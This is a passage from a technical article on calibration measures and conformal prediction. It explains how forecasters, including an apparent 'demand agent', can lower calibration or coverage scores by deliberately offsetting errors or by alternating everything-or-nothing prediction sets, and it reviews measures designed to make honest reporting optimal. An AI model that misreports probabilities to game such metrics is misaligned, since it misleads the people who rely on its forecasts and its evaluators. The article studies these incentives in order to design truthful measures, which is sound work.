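where $f$ ranges over functions with values between −1 and 1 that change no faster than their argument. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.54 therefore receive almost the same weight, and an error on one can cancel an error on the other.

Their algorithm exploits this. For 10,000 flips of a fair coin, it forecasts 0.5 on each of the first 5,000. Suppose 2,540 come up heads, leaving a balance of +40. The algorithm then raises its forecast to about 0.538. An increase of 0.008 would cancel the surplus, on average, over the remaining 5,000 flips, and the other 0.030 makes it very likely that the balance reaches zero sooner. The balance now falls by about 0.038 per flip on average, so it reaches zero after roughly 1,040 flips, and the algorithm starts again on the flips that are left. This stretch adds at most about 2.5 to the sum in the formula,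 whereas an honest forecaster, who keeps forecasting 0.5, would expect the balance to stay at 40.

Each forecast of 0.538 is an offsetting error, since the forecaster knows the coin is fair. But these roughly 1,040 forecasts add only about 0.00015 to the average Brier score of the full record, far less than the misreports in the block example. The theorem shows that the incentive to misreport is nearly universal for this measure, but not that acting on it always does much harm.

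The same trick doesn't work on ordinary ECE, which treats 0.5 and 0.538 as separate groups. Their balances would be about +40 and −40, so the forecaster would have doubled its error.

### Calibration without knowledge

Misreporting can help a forecaster that knows the true probabilities. In 1998, the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Rakesh Vohra proved that even a forecaster that knows nothing can be calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of outcomes. Their later survey, *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), gives a short proof.

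The proof treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the weather to make the forecaster as poorly calibrated as possible. Suppose Nature had to reveal its strategy first, including any randomisation. The forecaster could then work out the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest $1/k$ and be nearly calibrated over a long enough period. By the minimax theorem, if both players in a finite game of this kind can randomise, neither benefits from the other committing first. So some randomised forecasting rule must do just as well against every sequence of weather, without knowing Nature's strategy.

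The forecasting rule has to randomise. Otherwise, an adversary who controlled the weather could predict each forecast and make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%, and no forecaster would be calibrated. Foster and Vohra conclude that calibration cannot distinguish a forecaster with no meteorological knowledge from one who knows the true probabilities.

The minimax argument proves that such a rule exists but reveals little about how it works. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an explicit rule that works by offsetting past errors. The forecaster uses only a grid of values, such as multiples of 10%, and tracks the balance $B_p$ for each. If some value has a balance of zero, it forecasts that value. Otherwise it finds two neighbouring values, the lower with a positive balance and the higher with a negative one. Such a pair always exists, because a forecast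 of 0% can only be too low and a forecast of 100% can only be too high. The forecaster then chooses between the two at random, favouring the one whose balance is closer to zero.

Suppose 60% has a balance of +2 and 70% a balance of −1. The forecaster says 60% with probability 1/3 and 70% with probability 2/3. The quantity to control is the old balance times the new error, which is negative when the new error offsets the old ones. If it rains, its expected value is

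$$\tfrac13(2)(0.4)+\tfrac23(-1)(0.3)\approx 0.07,$$

and if it stays dry,

$$\tfrac13(2)(-0.6)+\tfrac23(-1)(0.7)(-1)\approx 0.07.$$

The result is the same whatever the weather. The small error that remains comes from the gap between 60% and 70%, and a finer grid shrinks it. Foster and Hart prove that, over a long enough record, the average calibration error goes to zero as the grid becomes finer. They suggest that "backcasting" would be a better name than forecasting, because the method improves the past record without predicting anything.

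Like Perdomo and Recht's rule, the method involves no offsetting errors in the strict sense when the forecaster has no estimate of its own. An expert who used it would make such errors because, as Foster and Hart observe in *Calibeating*, the expert would have to ignore everything they knew about the weather.

Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, proves that the ignorant forecaster can also pass more demanding tests, such as those that check only the days after rain or only every other day. Each test compares the average forecast with the observed frequency for certain days and events. If an inspector draws a test at random from a known distribution, the forecaster has a method that passes almost every possible test, whatever happens. The forecaster can also pass every test on any numbered list, even an infinite one.

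Lehrer's method extends the demand agent's trick to many scores at once. In the simplest case, a finite number of tests all apply every day. Let the vector $S_n$ hold the accumulated error on each test after $n$ days, and let $g$ hold the errors that the next forecast will add. The forecaster chooses its forecast so that the inner product $\langle S_n,g\rangle$ is never positive, which means that the new errors, taken together, do not point in the direction of the old ones. Then

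$$|S_{n+1}|^2=|S_n|^2+2\langle S_n,g\rangle+|g|^2\le|S_n|^2+|g|^2.$$

If $|g|$ never exceeds $b$, the accumulated error is at most $b\sqrt n$ and the average error is at most $b/\sqrt n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. With only one test, the condition is that each new error has the opposite sign to the accumulated error.

Foster and Vohra describe a still broader result by the economist Alvaro Sandroni. If a forecaster who knows the truth is very likely to pass a test that is decided after a finite number of forecasts, an ignorant forecaster can pass it with the same probability. This holds whether or not the test is based on calibration. Keeping the test secret does not help if the forecaster knows which tests are possible, since it can prepare for a random mixture of them.

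The result has limits in practice. Lance Fortnow and Vohra found a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only if it can factor large numbers, which no known method does efficiently on ordinary computers. The result also concerns a forecaster judged alone, and Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart showed that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing a test that checks each forecaster's calibration separately for each combination of its rivals' forecasts.

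### The case for calibrating by design

Researchers who build these algorithms know that they work by offsetting past errors, but value them for their guarantee. Most forecasting methods perform well only if the future resembles the past in some specified way, while a calibration algorithm's guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes. Foster and Hart also give a version that needs no randomisation, for a measure that groups nearby forecasts gradually. Its guarantee holds even if whoever determines the outcome sees the forecast first.

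The guarantee is valuable when someone other than the forecaster acts on the forecast. Foster and Hart describe a traveller who lands in an unfamiliar city and hears a rain forecast. If forecasts everywhere are calibrated, the traveller can carry an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain exceeds 70%, without studying how the local forecaster uses numbers. A more cautious traveller can apply a 20% threshold to the same forecast.

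In another reported example, a large online retailer had used an uncalibrated model for years, and its purchasing team had learned to buy more than the model suggested. When the company switched to a calibrated and much more accurate neural network, it lost money until the team stopped buying extra. If both models had been calibrated, the company would have benefited from the better one immediately.

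The retailer's case supports calibration as a property of forecasts that people use, but it gives much less support to calibration error as a test of who forecasts well. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) argues that a forecaster can achieve calibration with no knowledge of what generates the data, so calibration alone cannot reveal expertise. Foster and Hart similarly argue that calibration on yes-or-no events is so easy to achieve that it should not surprise anyone, even in forecasters with good reputations, such as the election site FiveThirtyEight. They do not suggest that these forecasters hedge on purpose, but they think it would be worth checking whether current errors tend to balance past ones.

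*Calibeating* shows how a forecaster can gain calibration without sacrificing expertise, as *Proper Calibeating* (2026) informally describes it. Foster and Hart start from an existing forecaster and replace each of its forecasts with the frequency observed on earlier days when it gave the same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the days given a 70% chance, the next 70% forecast becomes 40%. Over a long record, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original forecaster's calibration score, on any sequence of outcomes.

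An offsetting forecaster that had said 70% too often on dry days would look for a day when rain was certain and say 70% again. The relabelling method instead uses the record to correct the forecasts, replacing this source's "70%" with 40% and so keeping the information it carries. The relabelled forecasts need not be calibrated, but Foster and Hart also construct a randomised version that guarantees both calibration and a Brier score no higher than the original forecaster's refinement score, apart from small error terms.

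Foster and Hart recommend judging experts by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone. The Brier score would have ranked the two forecasters of the six events correctly. But Foster and Vohra point out that proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, can compare two forecasters but cannot validate one on its own, because the evaluator would have to know beforehand how unpredictable the events were. A Brier score of 0.25 is the best anyone can expect on fair coin flips, but it is a poor result in a town where it predictably rains every other day.

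## Can a calibration measure make honesty the best policy?

A calibration measure is *truthful* if a forecaster gets the lowest expected error by reporting its real probabilities. Proper scoring rules are truthful by definition, but they are not complete, since a forecaster that honestly reports 50% for fair coin flips has an expected Brier score of 0.25 however long the record is. With expected calibration error (ECE), that forecaster's error shrinks towards zero as the record grows, but forecasters can lower their error by misreporting.

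Hartline and colleagues explain why the two goals seem to conflict. In the town where it rains every other day, the forecaster who always says 50% and the one who correctly says 0% or 100% are both calibrated, so a complete measure should give both an error near zero. A third forecaster says 25% on dry days and 75% on rainy ones. It never rains when this forecaster says 25%, so a sound measure must give these forecasts a large error. But a truthful measure lowers the error when a forecast moves towards the outcome, so it must give the third forecaster a smaller error than the one who always says 50%.

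The conflict between forecasting honestly and getting a good calibration score disappears if the events are independent and every forecast comes before the first result. If results arrive between forecasts, no measure can avoid the conflict entirely, although some come very close.

### Scoring a random part of the record

A forecaster can offset an error because it knows that both the error and its opposite will count. Haghtalab and colleagues make this uncertain. To compute their *subsampled smooth calibration error*, the evaluator includes each event with probability one half, calculates the smooth calibration error of the included events, and averages over all possible selections $S$:

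$$\mathrm{SSCE}=\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\,\sup_f\sum_{t\in S} f(p_t)\,(x_t-p_t)\Bigr].$$

As before, $f$ ranges over functions that give nearby forecasts nearly equal weights. The formula leaves out the division by $T$.

In the six-event example, an honest forecaster misses by 0.5 on the coin flip in each block. These misses add up to 1 if the flips agree and cancel if the flips differ, so the ordinary smooth error averages 0.5. The offsetting forecaster follows each miss with an equal and opposite one, which brings its error to 0.

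With subsampling, an honest block contributes 0 if the flip isn't selected, which happens half the time, and otherwise +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. An offsetting block contains two opposite misses. It contributes 0 if both or neither are selected, which also happens half the time, and otherwise +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. The two kinds of block therefore have the same distribution. Over both blocks, each forecaster's total is 1 in size with probability 1/8 and 0.5 with probability 1/2, so each has an expected error of 0.375.

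Honesty is still not quite optimal. A forecaster can lower its expected error to 0.3125 by reporting honestly unless the two flips agree, in which case it misreports one event in the second block whose outcome is certain.

The remaining incentive is larger when the events with certain outcomes come late. In the 300-event record whose 100 flips all come first, cancelling the flips' total error lowers the ordinary smooth error from about 4 to 0. It lowers the subsampled error only from about 2.8 to 2.1, because the errors no longer cancel exactly when events are dropped at random.

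Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the possible gain is always limited in this way. Any forecast for a fair coin misses by at least 0.5 at least half the time. If a record contains $N$ such misses, a random selection of them typically has a total error of order $\sqrt N$, even if the misses cancel exactly in the full record. An honest forecaster's misses are already random, so its error has the same order. Haghtalab and colleagues extend the argument to events of any probability, including dependent events. They show that honest forecasting always has an expected error within a constant factor of the lowest possible, but their theorem does not give the constant.

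The evaluator has to average over selections or draw one only after the last forecast, because the forecaster could offset errors within a selection announced in advance. With averaging, even a forecaster whose errors cancel exactly in the full record receives an error of order $\sqrt T$. Divided by $T$, this error shrinks as the record grows, but in a short record it can hide a small miscalibration.

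Even with subsampling, a forecaster can achieve a low error without expertise. Haghtalab and colleagues show that a forecaster with no knowledge of the events can keep its subsampled error to order $\sqrt T$, even if an adversary chooses each outcome after seeing the earlier forecasts. They consider this a virtue because it means a low error is always achievable.

### Two bins for a batch of forecasts

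Even without seeing any results, a forecaster can lower most calibration errors by giving every case the same forecast, like the doctor who says 30% for all twenty patients. Hartline and colleagues designed the *averaged two-bin calibration error* (ATB) to remove this advantage in the batch problem. The evaluator picks a boundary $q$ between 0 and 1 and puts forecasts below it in one bin and the rest in another. It adds up the signed errors in each bin, squares the two totals and averages over all boundaries:

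$$\mathrm{ATB}=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{1}{T^2}\left(\Bigl(\sum_{p_t<q}(x_t-p_t)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{p_t\ge q}(x_t-p_t)\Bigr)^2\right)\right].$$

To see why honesty is optimal, let $p_t^*$ be the real probability of event $t$. For any bin $B$, the expected squared total is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{t\in B}(x_t-p_t)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]=\Bigl(\sum_{t\in B}(p_t^*-p_t)\Bigr)^2+\sum_{t\in B}p_t^*(1-p_t^*).$$

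The first term on the right is the forecaster's bias, which is zero for an honest forecaster. The second is the variance of the outcomes. The events are independent, so their variances add, and each event belongs to exactly one bin, so the total variance over both bins is the same wherever the boundary falls. The forecaster can't reduce that total by moving forecasts from one bin to another.

The usual squared version of binned ECE lacks this protection because it divides each squared total by the number of forecasts in the bin. If every event has the same variance, an honest forecaster's expected error is proportional to the number of bins it uses. Putting all its forecasts into one bin instead of ten therefore cuts the expected error by a factor of ten. Hartline and colleagues also repair this measure by making all bins the same size.

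Under ATB, giving everyone the same forecast can tie with honesty but never beat it. Suppose one patient has a 1/3 risk of relapse and another has a 2/3 risk. Honest forecasts have an expected ATB of 1/9, and so do two forecasts of 1/2, because their biases cancel. If both patients instead come at random from a population split equally between the two risks, they will sometimes have the same risk, and then the biases won't cancel. Across such pairs, always forecasting 1/2 has an expected ATB of 1/8, while honesty still has 1/9. Hartline and colleagues prove that honesty is the unique best policy for a forecaster that must choose its rule before the cases are drawn.

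Two bins are enough to detect miscalibration because the boundary between them moves. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to events that happen 40% of the time and a 70% chance to an equal number that happen 60% of the time. With a single bin, these errors would cancel, as in the demand agent's score. Any boundary between 30% and 70% separates them. If the evaluator uses the absolute values of the totals instead of their squares, the result is always between two thirds and six times the smooth calibration error.

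ATB is no longer truthful if the forecaster sees results along the way. Suppose both flips in the six-event example come up 1. The honest forecaster's two misses of 0.5 fall into the same bin for every boundary, so its ATB is $1^2/36 = 1/36$. The offsetting forecaster's misses cancel within that bin, so its ATB is 0.

The variance argument fails here because the forecaster's bias now depends on earlier outcomes. If $e$ is the error on a flip and the forecaster follows it with an error of $-e$, then

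$$\mathbb{E}[(e-e)^2]=\mathbb{E}[e^2]+\mathbb{E}[e^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[e^2]=\tfrac14+\tfrac14-\tfrac12=0.$$

In a batch, the forecaster can't choose a later error to match $e$, so the term that links the two errors averages zero.

Even in a batch, ATB can reward dishonest forecasts if the events are not independent. Suppose two people in one household will either both fall ill or both stay well, with equal probability. Honest forecasts of 50% have an expected ATB of 0.25. Forecasts of 25% and 75% put the two people in different bins half the time, which lowers the expected error to about 0.20. ATB therefore guarantees exact truthfulness only when the events are independent and the forecaster sees no results until the end.

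### When people act on the forecasts

A measure can reward honesty without protecting the people who rely on the forecasts. The *U-calibration* error is the largest *regret* among everyone who might act on the forecasts, whatever they stand to gain or lose. A person's regret is how much worse they did by following the forecasts than they would have done by acting on the best constant forecast throughout. A small U-calibration error therefore guarantees that nobody would have done much better by always taking the same action. A small subsampled smooth error doesn't guarantee this, because the error barely changes when a forecast moves from 49% to 51%, even though that move changes the decision of someone who acts only above 50%.

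Qiao and Zhao (2025) show in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that subsampling alone does not make U-calibration truthful. One reason is that the measure rewards hedging, which means exaggerating how uncertain the events are.

Suppose the chance of rain is 20% on each of 200 days and 80% on each of another 200, and it rains on 45 of the first 200. Getting wet costs someone a dollar, and carrying an umbrella costs them 21 cents, so they leave it at home when the honest forecast is 20%. Over those 200 days, getting wet costs them $45, but carrying the umbrella would have cost $42. If the forecaster says 40% and 60% instead of 20% and 80%, this person always carries the umbrella and has no regret.

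Someone for whom carrying an umbrella costs 30 cents does worse with the hedged forecasts. On the 20% days, this person now spends $60 carrying it instead of losing $45 to the rain. But this doesn't count as a loss under U-calibration, because carrying the umbrella every day would also have been the best fixed habit. Qiao and Zhao prove that in examples like this one, hedging makes the expected error exponentially small in the number of days, while an honest forecaster's error grows like $\sqrt T$ before division by $T$. The forecaster can hedge without seeing any results, so this is not offsetting.

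Their alternative is the *step calibration error*, which compares forecasts with outcomes below every possible threshold $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{stepCE}=\sup_{\alpha}\Bigl|\sum_{p_t\le\alpha}(x_t-p_t)\Bigr|.$$

Under step calibration, hedging raises the error. It rained on 45 of the 200 drier days. The honest forecasts implied 40 rainy days, a gap of 5, while the hedged forecasts implied 80, a gap of 35. A low step calibration error also limits the regret of everyone who relies on the forecasts, because it is never less than a fixed fraction of the U-calibration error.

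A forecaster could still offset errors under plain step calibration, so Qiao and Zhao average it over random selections of events, as Haghtalab and colleagues do. On the six events, this *subsampled step calibration* error is 0.375 for both the honest and the offsetting forecaster, the same as the subsampled smooth error. For independent events in general, an honest forecaster's error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

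The guarantee is weaker if an event's probability depends on earlier outcomes. In this case, Qiao and Zhao assume that noise affects each probability, for example by spreading it evenly over a range of width $c$. Honest forecasting comes within a factor of order $\sqrt{\log(1/c)}$ of the lowest error, plus a term that grows only as a power of $\log(T/c)$. The factor grows slowly as the noise shrinks, but they show it can't be improved for this measure.

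Without noise, honesty can do far worse than another strategy. Suppose the chance of rain starts at 50% and rises after a wet day and falls after a dry one, first by half a percentage point and then by half as much each time. If the first three days are wet, dry and wet, the honest forecasts for them are 50%, 50.5% and 50.25%, and the next is 50.375%. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50.375% carries it on the dry day and gets wet on the other two. However long the sequence runs, there is a threshold at which every decision is wrong.

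An honest forecaster's U-calibration error therefore grows in proportion to $T$. If the probabilities stay close enough to 50%, a forecaster who says 50% every day keeps the error to order $\sqrt T$. Qiao and Zhao prove that every complete measure that limits everyone's regret has a similar problem. But the example relies on changes in probability far finer than a real forecaster could estimate, about a hundred-millionth by the twentieth day.

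### Why exact truthfulness is impossible in sequence

Hartline and colleagues left open whether a measure for sequential forecasts could be exactly truthful, complete and sound. In August 2026, Gokul and colleagues proved that no measure can be all three, even when the events are independent. Their proof relies on cases where an honest forecaster is so unlucky that its record looks like a bad forecaster's.

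Suppose a forecaster predicts whether each of ten fair coin flips will land heads, then predicts ten events that are certain to happen. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that every flip lands tails. An honest forecaster would then have ten 50% forecasts for events that didn't happen, followed by ten correct 100% forecasts. If it instead forecast 50% for the certain events too, it would look perfectly calibrated, because exactly ten of the twenty events it gave a 50% chance would have happened. A forecaster that does this only after ten tails, and is otherwise honest, has the same calibration error as an honest one for every other sequence of flips.

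This suggests a contradiction for measures that ignore the order of events. If the records are long enough, a sound and complete measure should give the balanced record a better score than the unlucky one. The full proof also covers measures that consider order, such as one that gives later forecasts more weight.

It starts with two ways of generating a record, both using a fair coin to decide every outcome. The calibrated method always records a forecast of 50%. The miscalibrated method records 50% next to each 0 and 100% next to each 1, so the events it gives a 50% chance never happen. Over a long enough record, a complete and sound measure gives the calibrated method a lower expected error.

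We can switch from the calibrated method to the miscalibrated one entry at a time, starting with the first. The expected error is higher after all the switches than before them, so switching at least one entry, $m$, must raise it. The two methods write the same forecast when the outcome is 0, so the increase must come from cases in which the outcome is 1 and a forecast of 100% replaces one of 50%. This increase is an average over all possible sequences of earlier entries, so 50% must score better than 100% after at least one of those sequences.

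Gokul and colleagues then construct events for which 100% is the honest forecast at that point. Each earlier event is a fair coin flip if its forecast in the sequence is 50%, and certain if its forecast is 100%. Event $m$ is also certain, and all later events are fair coin flips. If every earlier flip comes up 0, an honest forecaster produces the sequence after which 50% scores better than the honest 100%.

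A strategic forecaster can therefore report honestly except after this one history, when it says 50% about an event it knows will happen. Its expected error is lower than the honest forecaster's on that history and the same on all others. The false forecast is an offsetting error, because the forecaster would have said 100% if the earlier flips had gone differently.

The incentive may be tiny, because the forecaster must wait for an unlikely history. Let $\Delta_T$ be the difference in expected error between the miscalibrated and calibrated methods. The forecaster's expected gain is then at least

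$$\frac{2^{2-T}}{T}\,\Delta_T.$$

This is about $2\times10^{-7}$ of $\Delta_T$ for 20 events and about $3\times10^{-32}$ of $\Delta_T$ for 100 events. The formula gives a minimum, so the incentive under a particular measure can be much larger, as it is under ECE.

The argument also works with events less likely than a coin flip, which produce long runs of zeros more often. A hundred coin flips are never all 0 in practice, but if 99 events each have a 10% chance, none of them happens about three times in 100,000. Gokul and colleagues use this to show that, for any complete and sound measure and any $\rho$ below 1, the largest possible gain eventually exceeds a constant times $\rho^T$. The gain therefore can't shrink at any fixed exponential rate as records get longer, though it can come close.

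Another result limits how well a measure can distinguish right forecasts from wrong ones if it must be exactly truthful even for dependent events. Suppose events happen 75% of the time. Gokul and colleagues prove that, under any such measure, a forecaster who always says 50% has an expected error at most three times that of an honest forecaster who says 75%, however long the record is. An evaluator must therefore penalise the right forecast at least a third as much as the wrong one. The Brier score fits this rule, with expected scores of 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0.1875 for the 75% forecast.

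Pahan Dewasurendra independently reached related impossibility results in two 2026 manuscripts. According to Gokul and colleagues, these results assume that the measure is truthful even when events depend on one another. They are therefore closer to the 75% result than to the main theorem, which assumes truthfulness only for independent events.

### Allowing for bad luck

Since the remaining incentive can be so small, Gokul and colleagues also look for measures that are almost truthful. They start with an existing calibration error, subtract an allowance $\tau$ for sampling error, and replace any negative result with zero. They then add the mean squared error with a small weight $\lambda$:

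$$\mathrm{Cal}=\max(\mathrm{Err}-\tau,\,0)+\lambda\cdot\frac1T\sum_t(p_t-x_t)^2.$$

The allowance $\tau$ removes most of the reason to offset. If an honest forecaster's error rarely exceeds $\tau$, the first term is usually zero, and no strategy can make it negative. A forecaster can expect to gain at most the average amount by which an honest forecaster's error exceeds $\tau$ on this term.

With the allowance alone, though, small misreports would often go unpenalized. The squared error, which is the Brier score, penalizes every misreport in expectation. It also allows a relative comparison. Let $V$ be the average variance of the outcomes, and suppose the honest forecaster's expected excess over the allowance is at most $\eta V$. Its total expected error is then at most $(\eta+\lambda)V$. Every forecaster has an expected squared error of at least $V$, so no strategy can have a total expected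 error below $\lambda V$. The honest forecaster is therefore within a factor of $1+\eta/\lambda$ of the lowest possible error.

Both $\tau$ and $\lambda$ shrink towards zero as the record grows, so the new measure stays complete and sound if the original was. If the original is the smooth calibration error, the factor approaches 1 almost exponentially fast. For long records, this is a much stronger guarantee than the unspecified constant for subsampling, and it also holds when events depend on one another.

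If the starting point is the smooth error, the guarantee requires $T\tau^2$ to be at least 200, as Gokul and colleagues state it. An evaluator with 400 forecasts would then need an allowance of about 0.71, which would excuse almost any forecaster. An allowance of 0.05 would require 80,000 forecasts. ECE is unsuitable as a starting point for any number of forecasts, because it can stay large for an honest forecaster that never repeats a forecast.

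The *kernel calibration error* works better for short records. It multiplies the errors of every pair of forecasts and gives more weight to pairs with similar forecasts:

$$\mathrm{kCE}=\left(\frac1{T^2}\sum_{s,t}(x_s-p_s)(x_t-p_t)\,e^{-|p_s-p_t|}\right)^{1/2}.$$

Gokul and colleagues give an upper bound of $V/(4T\tau)$ on an honest forecaster's expected excess over the allowance, for records of any length. No strategy can gain more than this on the first term. Since $V$ can't exceed 1/4, the bound is at most 0.0031 for 400 forecasts and an allowance of 0.05. If all 400 events are fair coin flips, the honest forecaster's expected excess is only about 0.0004.

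At this length, the evaluator would need a fairly large squared-error weight, $\lambda=0.125$, to guarantee that honesty is within 10% of the lowest possible error. A perfect forecaster of fair coins would then receive about 0.03 from the squared error alone, so the total would still partly reflect how predictable the events were. The evaluator can avoid misreading the total by reporting the two terms separately.

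Bad luck can still make an offsetting error worthwhile, as the impossibility theorem predicts, but this will almost never happen. Take the 300-event record again, with 100 coin flips first, an allowance of $1/\sqrt{300}$, or about 0.058, and a weight of 0.125. An honest forecaster exceeds the allowance only if the number of heads differs from 50 by at least 18, which happens in about four records in 10,000. If there are 70 heads, saying 50% about a later event that certainly won't happen lowers the first term by about 0.0017 and raises the second by only about 0.0001.

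The allowance makes small miscalibrations hard to detect. A forecaster who says 54% on 400 fair coin flips stays within an allowance of 0.05 in about two records out of three. One who says 60% exceeds the allowance by about 0.05 on average and is easy to distinguish from an honest forecaster.

Much of the detail that the allowance hides couldn't be recovered from the data anyway. In 400 coin flips, chance alone typically moves the share of heads about 2.5 percentage points away from one half. Hartline and colleagues prove that no calibration measure can reliably detect miscalibration much smaller than order $1/\sqrt T$, which is the same order as the allowance. ATB needs no allowance and makes honesty exactly optimal if the evaluator can withhold results until the end and the events are independent, but it has the same detection limit.

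## What happens when a system must hit a fixed long-run error rate?

Calibration measures apply to the probabilities of yes-or-no events. Many systems forecast a quantity instead and express their uncertainty with a *prediction set*, a range or list of values that should contain the true one. The demand agent might forecast 100 units, with a range of 85 to 115. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the set contains the true value, so an operator who asks for 90% coverage is asking for sets that miss the true value 10% of the time.

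*Conformal prediction* is a common way to choose the set's width from the sizes of past errors. With 99 past forecasts, the agent sorts the errors by size and takes the 90th smallest. If that error was 15 units and today's forecast is 100, today's set is 100 plus or minus 15. The next error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the sorted errors, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th.

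This argument requires the order of the days to carry no information, which is false if demand grows or becomes more erratic. Without some assumption about the data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage on each day. But by adjusting to its past errors, a method can guarantee that coverage will average 90% over a long record.

### Adjusting the level after each hit or miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the best-known method of this kind. It keeps a working error level $\alpha_t$, which starts at the target $\alpha$ and determines the width of the next set. A level of 10% selects the 90th of the 99 past errors, and a level of 5% selects the 95th. After each outcome, the method updates the level:

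$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05, each hit raises the level by 0.005, which slightly narrows the next set. Each miss lowers the level by 0.045, as much as nine hits raise it, and widens the next set.

The level can fall below 0%, where the set contains every possible value and is certain to hit, or rise above 100%, where the set is empty and certain to miss. Three misses in a row lower the level from 10% to 5.5%, then 1%, then −3.5%. At least the next seven sets then contain every possible value, so they don't help the person ordering stock decide how much to order.

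These useless sets are what makes the guarantee work. Adding up all the updates gives a telescoping sum:

$$\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1=\gamma\,(\alpha T-\text{number of misses}).$$

The left side cannot grow without limit, because the level never leaves the range from 0 to 1 by more than one step. If the level falls below 0, the next set is certain to hit, which raises the level, and if it rises above 1, the next set is certain to miss, which lowers it. In the example, whatever the data, the number of misses can be at most 3 above 10% of the number of forecasts and at most 19 below it. After 10,000 forecasts, the miss rate must therefore lie between 9.81% and 10.03%.

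A perfect forecaster, whose sets each had exactly a 90% chance of containing the true value, would typically miss about 30 more or fewer times than the expected 1,000 in 10,000 forecasts. The adaptive method stays closer to the target because it compensates for its misses. Gibbs and Candès argue that this compensation makes the errors negatively correlated, so a miss makes another miss less likely even if nothing about the data has changed.

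When the data are stable, the compensation moves the level away from its best value. Suppose each level matches the true chance of a miss, so that a level of 8% gives an 8% chance, and 10% is the right level every day. The working level then has a standard deviation of about 4.7 percentage points with a step size of 0.05, and about 1.5 points with 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments. But a smaller step makes the method slower to react when the data change. The update is also the same whether three misses come from more erratic demand, which calls for wider sets, or from bad luck, which does not.

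### Everything nine times, then nothing

A forecaster can hit a long-run error rate of 10% without knowing anything about what it is forecasting. It predicts the set of all possible values nine times, then deliberately misses once by predicting the empty set, and repeats. Its miss rate is exactly 10% after every tenth forecast, and its number of misses is never more than 0.9 away from 10% of the forecasts made so far. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes this rule in a footnote and calls it "cheating". *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* (Podkopaev, Xu and Lee, 2024) describes a version that chooses between the two sets at random.

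The adaptive method itself turns into this rule if its step size is large enough, as Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, point out. The effect is easiest to see in a common variant that adjusts the half-width $q_t$ of the set directly:

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha).$$

Suppose the agent's errors are never zero and never exceed 50 units, the half-width starts at 0, and the step size $\eta$ is 1,000. The first set misses, so the half-width jumps to 900. It then falls by 100 after each hit and returns to 0 after nine hits. The agent has then produced nine sets wide enough to contain any possible demand, followed by one with zero width.

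Tuning the step size for coverage alone would lead an operator towards this behaviour. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) bounds the error in coverage after $T$ forecasts by $(B+\eta)/(\eta T)$ for a constant step size $\eta$, where $B$ is the largest possible error. If $B$ is 50, the bound is $51/T$ for a step of 1 and $1.05/T$ for a step of 1,000, so the larger step has the better guarantee even though it makes the system useless.

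A milder form of the problem appears in real data. Liu and colleagues forecast the share price of American Express from 2008 to 2018 with a coverage target of 95%. DtACI, a method that tunes its own step size, achieved 95.6% coverage, but at least 10% of its sets were infinitely wide and so ruled out no price. The method that Liu and colleagues propose was further from the target, at 93.2%, but its sets were finite. Liu and colleagues call coverage alone "a meaningless metric" and compare methods by plotting average set size against coverage.

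Principato and Stoltz (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, treat the coverage and size of prediction sets as separate, conflicting goals. They note that existing methods generally guarantee only coverage.

Another approach is to score each set by its probability of containing the true value, given everything that happened before. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) adds up the absolute gaps between these probabilities and the target. The everything-or-nothing rule has a gap of 0.1 nine times and 0.9 once, a total of 1.8 for every ten forecasts, even though its long-run coverage is exactly on target. A set that is too wide cannot make up for one that is too narrow, just as the demand agent's errors stop cancelling when the operator averages their sizes.

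The evaluator needs more information for this measure, because a real record shows whether each set hit or missed but not how likely it was to hit. Liang and colleagues can analyse the measure because they assume the data points are independent, though their distribution may drift. They can also calculate it in simulations where they know the distribution.

Bastani and colleagues propose a remedy that uses only the record. They require the right coverage separately for each threshold that the method uses to form its sets, and for each of several groups of cases, such as age groups. The everything-or-nothing rule fails this check because one of its thresholds has 100% coverage and the other has 0%. But the check has the same structure as expected calibration error, with a separate tally for each threshold, so errors can still cancel within a tally.

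### How much accuracy does enforced coverage cost?

In November 2026, Gui, Barber and Ma worked out how much a strict coverage target must distort forecasts, in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. Their forecaster is not told whether the data are stable. It must keep its number of misses close to the target on every sequence, including one chosen by an adversary. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, it should also match an oracle as closely as possible. The oracle is a forecaster that is given the distribution and produces sets that each have exactly the target chance of a hit.

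A number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets how strict the target is. After any number of forecasts $T$, the number of misses must be within $\kappa T^{1-\beta}$ of $\alpha T$, where $\kappa$ is a constant. At $\beta=1$, the strictest setting, the allowed difference stays the same however long the record gets. The adaptive method with a constant step size is guaranteed to meet this strictest target.

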